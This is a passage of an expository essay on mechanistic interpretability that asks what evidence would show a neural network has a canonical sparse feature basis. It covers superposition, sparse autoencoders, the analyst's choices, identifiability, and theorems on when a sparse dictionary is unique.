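# What evidence would show that a neural network has a canonical sparse feature basis

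## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list per token. Each list is called an activation and can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, needs to break activations into parts that a person can study one at a time. A widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Two people who train SAEs on the same network can end up with different sets of directions. Researchers disagree about whether one of those sets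 could be the right one, meaning that it is determined by the network rather than by the analyst's choices.

### Neurons and directions

The obvious parts of an activation are its individual entries, the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient it would be if each neuron in an image classifier responded to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons do, but this seems to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active reveals little about the input.

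In some parts of a network, the individual entries of the activation vector have no special status. The main example is a transformer's residual stream, the running total that successive layers read from and add to. Multiplying that vector by any invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the weights that read it would change the coordinates but not the network's behaviour. The coordinates do matter where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, but polysemantic neurons occur there too.

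So interpretability researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature, a unit such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here x is the input and f(x) is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The matrix A has n rows and one column per feature, which gives that feature's direction. The code z(x) has one coefficient per feature, which is zero when the feature is absent. Only the step from code to activation is linear; the rule the network uses to detect that a text is French, for example, can be arbitrarily complicated. The best-known support for this linear form comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Feature Superposition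 in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), separates the weak claim that some concepts have this form from the strong claim that all do, and reports counterexamples to the strong claim.

The equation leaves open what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures. Yet either pair of directions can describe every point in the same plane, so linear algebra alone gives no reason to choose the first. Their working definition of a feature, which they call slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

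### Superposition

If A has no more columns than rows, the feature directions can all be perpendicular, so that reading one feature never picks up another. The superposition hypothesis is that trained networks store more features than they have dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, and an active feature looks like a faint activation of the features whose directions overlap with its own. This effect is called interference.

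A network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work out in full, two features share one number. The first pushes it to +1 and the second to −1. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the first feature from the number and the second from the number's negative. This fails only when both features are active and cancel. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the ReLU recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more features because, although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially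 with n.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn superposition in training, representing more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU at the output. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition never appeared in networks without the ReLU.

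In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) studied a close relative of this model, with an odd power in place of the ReLU. They proved that with a cube, n hidden dimensions and more than n³ features, each active with probability p, perpendicular storage lowers the reconstruction loss by order pn, while the best overlapping storage lowers it by order pn³, provided p is below roughly 1/n³.

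None of this establishes how much superposition there is in a real language model. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two perpendicular features are each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. This happened because a neuron that represents two contexts ambiguously can lower the prediction loss more than one that represents a single context cleanly. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The superposition hypothesis is a reasonable assumption, and the SAE programme depends on it.

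### How a sparse autoencoder works

An analyst who accepts the linear model has a large sample of activations f(x) and knows neither A nor z. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this with sparse dictionary learning, a problem that goes back to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s: find a list of directions such that every observed vector is a combination of only a few. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. In the notation used here, with hats for estimates, it computes

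ẑ = σ(W f + b)

f̂ = D ẑ + c

The encoder W compares the activation with m learned patterns and produces m numbers. The function σ, the sparsifier, sets most of them to zero. What remains is the estimated code ẑ, and each of its m entries is a latent. The decoder D has one column per latent, usually of length 1; those columns are the dictionary. Multiplying each by its coefficient and adding them up, along with a constant offset c, gives the rebuilt activation f̂. In the 2023 version the sparsifier is a ReLU, and training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

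‖f − f̂‖² + λ Σ|ẑᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the coefficients and so drives many of them to zero, and λ sets its strength.

For example, let n = 2 and m = 3, and suppose the network's features are three directions at 120 degrees to one another, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dictionary and the encoder both use these directions, and the encoder has no offsets. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which are interference, leaving the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which matches the original activation exactly.

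With λ = 0.1 the loss on this input is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. A strength of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss, 0.1975, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. The L1 penalty is known to bias strengths downwards in this way. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias by using TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

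Now suppose the second feature is also active, at strength 1. The activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder gets 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE understates the first feature and misses the second, leaving a squared error of 0.75. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth latent, and training points it along d₄ = (0.87, 0.5), the direction of this activation. Its encoder value is 1.73, the largest of the four, and 1.73d₄ reconstructs the activation perfectly. TopK with k = 1 would select it. Its L1 penalty would also be lower, at 1.73 units against 3 for the true code of 2 and 1. But d₄ is not one of the three features the example was built with. The loss depends on reconstruction error and sparsity, not on which features the network has or what later layers do with the activation. A latent for a frequent combination of features can therefore give a lower loss than separate latents for each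 feature.

Researchers mostly compare latents from different dictionaries by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) treated two latents as similar above 0.7 for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and above 0.4 for SAEs on the larger Gemma 2. They picked these thresholds after exploratory analysis. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.7 is far beyond chance. But it is still a loose standard, because it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In the example above, d₄ has a similarity of 0.87 with d₁, so a latent that mixes two features would pass as a match for one of them.

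### What the analyst chooses

The most visible choice is the width m, the number of latents in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues analysed one layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Researchers choose these widths, so they are not counts of the network's features. Many latents in a large dictionary may never fire. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were live.

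The analyst also sets the sparsity level, through λ or k. This setting interacts with dictionary width, since a wider dictionary can offer a closer single match for each activation. The random seed fixes the initial weights. Training lowers the loss from that starting point, and the loss may have many local minima.

The training data matter because an SAE can only learn directions contained in the activations it is trained on. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) first trained an SAE on text similar to GPT-4o's pretraining data, then trained it further on conversations because it was intended for use on a chat model.

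Architecture is the least obvious choice. TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average over a batch, and the resulting SAEs use very few latents on the token that marks the start of a text, where the activation holds little information. TopK also makes latents depend on each other, because a latent can be inactive on an input just because others scored higher. The GPT-4o study therefore replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training, so that each latent could be computed separately. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder, a single linear layer with a ReLU, because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features the network itself can't read, and partly because the network's own layers are similar. According to Shi and colleagues, whether this worry is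 justified has not been tested.

### A "basis" and the hope for true features

Strictly speaking, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete and is not a basis, because in a basis every vector has exactly one list of coefficients. In the three-direction example, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) all describe the same activation, and an input with all three features at equal strength produces the same activation as an input with none. Bricken and colleagues write of an "overcomplete linear basis", and the usage has stuck because the dictionary, like a basis, supplies the axes along which people describe activations. Sparsity is supposed to restore uniqueness by selecting the code with the fewest active entries, here (2, 0, 0). That would determine the code for a given dictionary but not which dictionary to use, and even an ordinary plane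 has infinitely many bases.

The hope that the dictionary might also be canonical dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues found latents that were far cleaner than neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. No single neuron came close to matching it. They also found that wider dictionaries replaced a broad latent with several narrower ones, which they called feature splitting. They conjectured that an idealised set of "true features" exists, that dictionary learning would recover it with a dictionary of unlimited size, and that smaller dictionaries summarise the same features more coarsely. If so, the dictionary's width would determine its resolution, and choosing a slightly wrong width would do little harm.

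They held this view tentatively. The same paper leaves open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, and it notes that under some theories the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed. Leask and colleagues later called the hoped-for list of features canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic, and argued that SAEs do not find it.

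A latent that reliably detects a certain kind of text is useful whether or not it belongs to a canonical basis, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whatever dictionary width suits the task. Whether the basis is canonical matters much more when someone treats a latent as a part of the network. The claim that a model "has a feature for" something, or that one feature causes another, is about the model only if another adequate dictionary would also support it. Similarly, if an auditor searches a dictionary for a safety-relevant feature and finds none, the result describes that dictionary, and is evidence about the network only to the extent that the dictionary is complete.

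## What it would mean for a feature basis to be canonical

Leask and colleagues define a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, and say they are uncertain whether any such set exists. Each of these terms needs an exact definition before evidence can help answer the question. The three requirements are separate, because a dictionary can meet any two and fail the third.

### Unique, complete and atomic

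A dictionary is unique if every other dictionary that does the job equally well is the same list with different labels. Doing the job equally well means matching it on reconstruction error, on the number of latents and on how many are active at once. Different labels can mean a different order, since latent 17 in one training run may be latent 4,032 in the next. They can also mean a different scale. Doubling a direction and halving its coefficients changes nothing, which is why most SAEs hold every direction at length 1. In symbols, D and D′ count as the same dictionary if

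D′ = D P S and z′ = S⁻¹ Pᵀ z

where P is a matrix that reorders the columns and S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that rescales them. Both versions give the same reconstruction, because D′z′ = Dz.

The sign of a feature's direction is arbitrary if its coefficient can be negative. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compares this to recording an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left. ReLU and TopK SAEs normally produce positive coefficients, so the sign is not arbitrary for them, and a direction and its opposite are two different latents.

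A canonical feature basis needs unique codes as well as a unique dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and the same accuracy and still activate different latents on the same input. The construction puts two pairs of directions in one plane. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it also equals the third plus the fourth. Both codes use two latents and leave no error, so neither measure favors one code over the other.

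Conversely, a network's activations can determine when each feature is active without determining its direction. Suppose a network has an "animal" feature with direction a and a "dog" feature with direction d, and "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. An input about a dog then gives a + d = 2a + (d − a). A dictionary with directions a and d − a therefore fits as well as one with a and d, and its latents are active on exactly the same inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses this identity to argue that features in a hierarchy can be recoverable by when they are active even if their directions are not strictly unique. Comparing the same two dictionaries by direction and by activity could therefore show different amounts of agreement.

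A dictionary is complete if its units together capture everything that the network represents in these activations. Completeness is usually measured by reconstruction error, but a dictionary can have a low average error and still miss rare features, because omitting a feature that is active on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average. Completeness alone is also easy to achieve, since the neurons reconstruct every activation perfectly, as does any other ordinary basis of the space.

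Atomicity is harder to define. A unit is atomic if it has no parts that should replace it on the list of features, but in an overcomplete dictionary a direction can be a sum of others without being a meaningful mixture of them. The test seems to be whether the parts vary separately. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. "Blue square" has parts, because blue also occurs with circles, and squares also come in red. A dictionary of six latents lists the colours and shapes and uses two latents per input, while a dictionary of nine lists the combinations and uses one.

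Variants of this example show how the three properties come apart:

- If only one latent may be active, the nine combinations are the only nine-latent dictionary that reconstructs every input perfectly. That dictionary is unique and complete, but it isn't atomic.
- Suppose instead that two latents may be active, and that every input has exactly one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. Add any vector v to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions. Every coloured shape still sums to the same activation. The six original latents are complete and atomic, but they aren't unique.
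- Now take three perpendicular features that never occur together, with equal typical strengths and unequal frequencies, and an SAE with only two latents. The lowest error comes from keeping the two commonest features. That dictionary is unique and its units are atomic, but it is incomplete.

The looseness in the six-latent case would disappear if the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. The blue squares would then span one plane and the blue circles another, and "blue" would be the only direction the two planes shared.

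In the limiting case where two features always occur together, with strengths in a fixed ratio, one latent reconstructs both perfectly, and the activations contain no evidence that there are two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes from this that an SAE should not be understood as revealing "the" unique feature basis. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a method that only reconstructs activations cannot separate features that never vary separately in the sample. It leaves open whether such a method could find a unique answer for all the other features.

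### Two clouds of points in a plane

Whether a unique dictionary exists depends on the shape of the cloud that the activations form. Two clouds in a plane show the extremes.

In the first example, each input activates one of two features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The features are equally common, and their strengths vary at random and can be positive or negative. Every point lies on one of two lines through the origin, 53 degrees apart. If only one latent may be active, a latent can reconstruct only the points on its own line, so a two-latent dictionary with no error has to contain these two directions. A wider dictionary with no error could add only duplicates and latents that never fire. This result depends on the limit on active latents, because if both may be active at once, any two directions that aren't parallel can reconstruct the whole plane.

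The second cloud is a round Gaussian, whose two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Rotating this cloud by any angle gives the same cloud. So if a dictionary achieves the lowest possible loss, rotating all its directions by 10 degrees, or any other angle, gives another dictionary with the same loss. More data and better training wouldn't help, because there is no best set of directions to find. If the cloud sits inside a 768-dimensional activation space, any competent method will still find the same plane every time, but its choice of directions within that plane will be arbitrary.

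Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent signals from linear mixtures of them. As Nelson, Fumero and colleagues recount, Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that the solution is determined up to order and scale if at most one of the signals is Gaussian. This condition excludes the round cloud, which is a mixture of two Gaussian signals.

The long and short axes of a stretched Gaussian cloud depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates if the next layer reads the activations only through a weight matrix. An invertible matrix applied to the activations and undone in the weights can make the cloud round without changing what the network does. The same operation on the first cloud moves the two lines but leaves two lines. This is a reason to want more from a canonical basis than the directions of greatest variance. It is also a small problem for SAEs, because they minimise squared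 distance, and whenever they leave some error, the features they find can also depend on the coordinates. Both points are weaker for most transformers, which normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. The weights can then compensate for a rotation or a reflection but not, in general, for a matrix that changes lengths, so a stretched cloud generally can't be made round without changing what the network does.

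### Use by the network

The first three conditions concern only the activations. The glossary in Leask and colleagues' paper describes canonical units as building blocks of a language model's computation, which implies a fourth condition, that the network must use these units.

The two-line cloud shows why the other three conditions don't guarantee this. Its dictionary is unique, complete and atomic as a description of the points. But suppose the next layer reads the activation (x, y) only through the sum x + 0.5y, which is 1 for both d₁ and d₂. The sum gives the strength of the active feature but doesn't indicate which feature is active, so the rest of the network computes with one quantity where the dictionary lists two. This could easily happen if the two lines came from the structure of the input text and an early layer just passed that structure along.

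A different next layer might read x − 0.75y and 1.25y. These values are 1 and 0 for d₁, and 0 and 1 for d₂, so this layer gets the strength of each feature separately. The two networks have identical activations at this point and therefore the same best dictionary. Only the second network uses the dictionary's units, but no analysis of these activations alone can tell the two networks apart.

The condition can also hold when uniqueness fails. Suppose the activations form the round cloud and the next layer applies a ReLU to x and to y. The computation gives those two axes a special role, but nothing in the shape of the cloud would lead an SAE trained on it to favor them. So the lack of a unique sparse description doesn't prove that a network has no preferred units.

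### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that a network has a canonical feature basis may mean any of these:

- The distribution of activations has one best sparse description.
- A particular algorithm finds the same description every time.
- The network computes with the units in that description.
- Other networks have the same units.

Whether there is one best description depends on the activations and on how one measures error and sparsity, not on any training run. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are sums of a few features, and the features occur in enough different combinations, then no other dictionary with the same width and sparsity level describes the activations exactly. They add that this does not prove that such features exist. They also note that the conclusion is so strong that it might count as evidence against the premise, especially as SAEs trained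 in different ways learn different latents. They answer that an SAE too small for the full list of features will recover the most common ones, and which features those are depends on the width and the data. Variation between SAEs is therefore compatible with a fixed underlying list, but it is not evidence for one.

Repeatability, by contrast, is a property of the algorithm. An SAE trained twice from the same initial weights, on the same data in the same order, can return identical dictionaries even for the round cloud, which has no best dictionary. A poor algorithm can return a different dictionary on each run even when the cloud has a best one.

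A basis could be canonical for one network without being shared by others. Peng and colleagues suggest that different networks might have activations f = Az and f = A′z, with different directions but the same code z. Networks have activation spaces of different sizes, and directions in different spaces can't be compared without some way of aligning them. A shared basis would therefore have to mean that corresponding units are active on the same inputs and equally strongly.

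Looser kinds of agreement between networks don't determine a basis. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues restate a theorem by Roeder and colleagues that language models with ideal training on unlimited data learn the same representations just before the output, up to an unknown linear transformation. Even this much agreement leaves every choice of directions open, because a linear transformation can turn any basis into any other.

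### Repeatable is weaker than correct

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that different training runs give the same result, from structural identifiability, which means that the results match the ground truth. Earlier work had often treated the two as one property.

The formal versions start from the set of all parameter settings θ that minimise the expected loss. Let f_θ be the representation that a setting produces, and let H be the group of differences one has agreed to ignore, such as order and sign. The representation is statistically identifiable, to within an error ε, if for any two such settings θ and θ′ there is some h in H with

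‖f_θ − h(f_θ′)‖ ≤ ε

It is structurally identifiable if there is a true target u such that, for every such θ, some h in H gives

‖h(f_θ) − u‖ ≤ ε

With the differences ignored here, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because solutions close to one target are also close to one another. The converse fails, and their example is ordinary regression with the wrong model. Suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. With enough data, the fit is always y = x − 1/6. The slope of 1 is repeatable, but it belongs to the straight line nearest to the curve, and the curve itself has no single slope. In the same way, a dictionary that every SAE run agreed on might be the nearest sparse linear description of activations that are neither sparse nor linear in the required sense.

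Principal component analysis (PCA) illustrates the same point with directions. It finds the direction along which a cloud varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. It uses no random seed, and its solution is unique up to sign unless two variances are equal. On the two-line cloud, the first component is (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the lines and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second is (0.45, −0.89). Every run returns these two directions, but neither is a feature that generated the points. The first component would still count as a match under the loose 0.7 threshold, because its cosine similarity with each feature is 0.89.

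Changing the data exposes the problem. If the first feature becomes three times as common as the second, the angle between the first component and d₁ falls from 27 to 10 degrees, while the two lines stay where they were. Peng and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity when they fitted PCA to embeddings of different text collections, where few of the components matched.

What would count as the truth for a neural network is less obvious than the definition suggests. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues take u to be a hidden part of the process that generated the data, such as the position of a square in an image. A canonical basis must instead match the quantities the network computes with, which can differ from those that generated the data. For example, the network that reads only x + 0.5y doesn't use either of the two features separately, even though they generated the points.

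For SAEs, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello adopt the statistical version, which requires that independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They choose it because it can be tested without knowing a real network's true features, which are unknown. They describe it as a prerequisite for the stronger property of matching those features. If two runs find different units, they can't both have found the true ones.

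### What agreement and disagreement can show

Training runs may disagree because there is no canonical dictionary, or because the training method fails to find it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello generated artificial activations, without noise, from a known list of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, so a sparse dictionary existed by construction. They then trained SAEs on these activations from different random seeds and paired up the latents. With the standard TopK design, paired latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.61. From that figure alone, an analyst might have wrongly concluded that the data had no sparse dictionary.

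The SAE caused much of the problem, because its TopK latents could only be positive while the artificial coefficients could also be negative. Allowing negative coefficients raised the similarity to 0.935. A further version penalized overlap between directions that are active together and used an encoder that refines its code over several steps. It reached a similarity of 0.999 and cut the squared error from 0.447 to 0.001.

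The same remedy did not work on a real network. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the full design again lowered the error, from 0.166 to 0.148, but similarity between runs was 0.80, against 0.81 for plain TopK. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that training gets stuck, and say the SAEs may also be too small. These activations may also have no single best dictionary, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

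Disagreement between runs is much more informative when the runs have clearly succeeded. If two different dictionaries both reconstruct every activation exactly, at the same width and sparsity, they are a counterexample to uniqueness, and a training failure can't explain their disagreement. SAEs on real activations always leave some error, which weakens the argument by an amount that depends on how large the error is and whether the runs reached equally low losses.

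An average can also hide the fact that only part of a dictionary is canonical. If the two-line cloud lies in one plane and the round cloud in a perpendicular plane, and each input comes from one cloud or the other, two directions will recur in every successful run and the rest will differ. A report that half the latents matched could describe this case, or it could describe a fully determined dictionary when each run had learned only half of it.

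Agreement between runs is ambiguous as well, because runs that differ only in their seed share the same data, architecture, loss, width and sparsity level. If an analyst trains SAEs on the coloured shapes with nine latents and one active at a time, every successful run will find the nine combinations. Running more seeds would add no evidence that "blue square" is a basic unit, but allowing two active latents might.

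Agreement is therefore stronger evidence for a canonical basis the less likely it would be without one. One way to estimate this likelihood is to repeat the whole procedure on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. This data has the same directions of high and low variance but no sparse features. If latents match across seeds as often on the Gaussian data as on the real activations, the matches are not evidence of sparse features.

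## Mathematical conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique

Several theorems give conditions under which two accurate dictionaries must agree. Knowing these conditions makes disagreement between training runs easier to interpret. Each theorem assumes that the activations are sparse combinations of a fixed list of directions. It also requires that the directions not overlap too much and that features occur in enough different combinations and strengths.

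A dictionary can give every activation a unique code without being the only dictionary that fits. Take three unit vectors in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, and suppose each input activates any two of them at any positive strengths. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the only pair that can produce a point inside a wedge with positive coefficients is the pair bordering it, so every activation has exactly one two-vector code. But turning all three directions by 10 degrees gives another dictionary that also reconstructs every activation perfectly, because the activations fill the whole plane.

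### One code for each activation

Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active latents, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and multiplying it by the dictionary gives zero. Some set of at most 2k directions must then be linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a linear combination of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. If the spark is greater than 2k, a requirement known as the spark condition, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer active latents.

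Any two of the 120-degree vectors are linearly independent, but all three sum to zero, so their spark is 3. The spark condition therefore holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2, where the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. A ReLU or TopK SAE would not produce the negative coefficient in the second code. The condition is stricter than necessary for those SAEs because it covers coefficients of either sign.

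Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. It is much easier to compute than the spark. By a standard result, any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent, so codes are guaranteed to be unique whenever k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. The 120-degree vectors have μ = 0.5, so k must be below 1.5 for this guarantee to hold. That allows one active latent, the same limit the spark gives.

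The spark condition rules out exact collisions between codes but allows near misses, which matter as soon as there is any reconstruction error. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules out near misses as well. A dictionary D has this property at level δ, for codes with up to s active entries, if every such code z satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

For two of the 120-degree vectors, the code (1, 1, 0) has squared length 2 and its activation has squared length 1, a ratio of 0.5. The code (1, −1, 0) gives a ratio of 1.5. These are the smallest and largest ratios for s = 2, so δ = 0.5. For s = 3, the code (1, 1, 1) gives an activation of zero, so δ = 1 and the lower bound is zero, which every activation satisfies. If the property holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, the distance between the activations of two k-sparse codes is at least √(1 − δ) times the distance between the codes.

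These conditions give very different answers at the size of a small research SAE, with activations in 768 dimensions, 4,096 latents and 40 active at once. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition as long as the space has at least 2k dimensions. In 768 dimensions that allows k up to 384. The coherence guarantee at k = 40 needs μ below 0.0127. But there is a limit to how far apart so many directions can be, the Welch bound:

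μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

For n = 768 and m = 4,096, the minimum possible coherence is about 0.0325, so no dictionary of that size can have the coherence guarantee beyond k = 15 active latents. For random directions, the closest pair typically has a similarity of about 0.19, which limits the guarantee to about three active latents.

Codes with 40 active latents may still be unique, because the coherence guarantee covers the worst case. It uses only the closest pair of directions and allows for every other pair being just as close. The artificial activations in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* have exactly 40 active latents. Nelson and colleagues gave dictionaries from separate runs of their best SAE design to orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that repeatedly adds the direction that best fits the part of the activation not yet explained. The solver chose almost the same latents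 from each dictionary, with an overlap of 0.997 between the two active sets, where 1 means identical sets.

The spark figure of 384, by contrast, is too generous. It assumes that activations are reconstructed without error and that the dictionary's directions are in no special arrangement, which is what "almost every dictionary" means. A network could store 80 related features in a part of the space with only 60 dimensions, and the spark condition would then fail for those features at k = 40. Moving the directions very slightly would formally restore the condition, but distinguishing one code from another would then require extremely accurate reconstruction.

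### One dictionary for the data

When the dictionary is unknown, the data have to determine it. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a finite number of inputs is enough. Let A be a dictionary of m directions that satisfies the spark condition for k active features. Then there are

N = k · C(m, k)²

codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m, whose activations determine A. Any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces those N activations exactly, with at most k latents active each time, is A up to order, scale and sign. The rival dictionary does not itself have to satisfy the spark condition.

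With six features and two active at once, there are 15 possible pairs and N is 2 × 15² = 450. Each pair gets 30 inputs, with the strengths chosen so that no two of the 30 activations are multiples of each other. Suppose a rival dictionary also reproduces all 450 activations. It has 15 pairs of latents, so at least two of the 30 activations that share a pair of true features must also share a pair of latents. Those two activations aren't multiples of each other, so they span a plane, and both the true pair and the rival pair must span that same plane. This matches each of the 15 true planes with a rival plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1. The matching rival planes must meet in the same line, and Hillar and Sommer's main lemma shows that one of the rival's directions lies along it. The same holds for the other five features.

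The 450 codes work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, but fewer are enough for one particular dictionary. If the strengths are drawn at random, k + 1 inputs for each combination determine the dictionary with probability one, for a total of 45 inputs in this example.

No SAE reproduces activations exactly, so the extension to noise matters more here. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that if a rival dictionary reproduces every activation to within a small enough error ε, each true direction has a counterpart in the rival within a constant times ε, after relabelling and rescaling. The constant depends on the angles between the subspaces that different combinations of features span and on how varied the feature strengths are. They also showed that the data need not include most combinations. If the six features are arranged in a ring and only neighbours occur together, there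 are six possible pairs, and 16 inputs for each pair, 96 in total, are enough. The rival has only 15 pairs of latents, so at least two of the 16 inputs must use the same pair.

One of their examples has a unique dictionary without unique codes, the reverse of the example with three vectors in the plane. Its dictionary consists of the five coordinate directions in five-dimensional space and a sixth direction that is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The six directions are arranged in a ring, and each activation combines two neighbours. These activations determine all six directions. But the first direction plus the third equals the sixth minus the fifth, so an activation made from the fifth and sixth features can have a second code that uses the first and third.

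An analyst also has to guess the number of features. If the guess is too high, the theorem guarantees only some of the directions. In the ring of six, each extra latent removes one feature from the guarantee, so a dictionary of seven must contain at least five of the six. The loss grows with the number of required combinations that contain each feature. In a ring of 4,096 features, where each input activates 40 in a row, each extra latent removes 39 features, so with 106 extra latents the guarantee covers none. The guarantee shrinks more slowly for other patterns of co-occurrence, but a guarantee that can vanish when the width is 2.6% too large is of little use to an analyst who chose the width to fit a computing budget.

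The amount of data the proofs require is even further from practice. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096. Hillar and Sommer's proof requires about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ inputs and Garfinkle and Hillar's about 5 × 10¹⁰¹, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million inputs. The theoretical counts are so large because the proofs have to rule out a rival dictionary that spreads inputs with the same true features over every possible set of latents. These counts are sufficient, but how many inputs are necessary is an open problem. In simulations with small examples, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success came close to one with a small fraction of the proven count.

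Garfinkle and Hillar also proved that if a dictionary and codes are drawn at random from continuous distributions, the resulting data have a unique and stable sparse description with probability one, given enough samples. So uniqueness is normal for data built from a sparse dictionary, but it is disputed whether a network's activations are built that way.

### Rivals of a different size

These results compare dictionaries at a sparsity level that the analyst is assumed to know. In practice, nobody knows how many features a network has or how many are active at once, and a wider dictionary with fewer active latents might describe the same activations equally well. Peng and colleagues address this problem in their first theorem.

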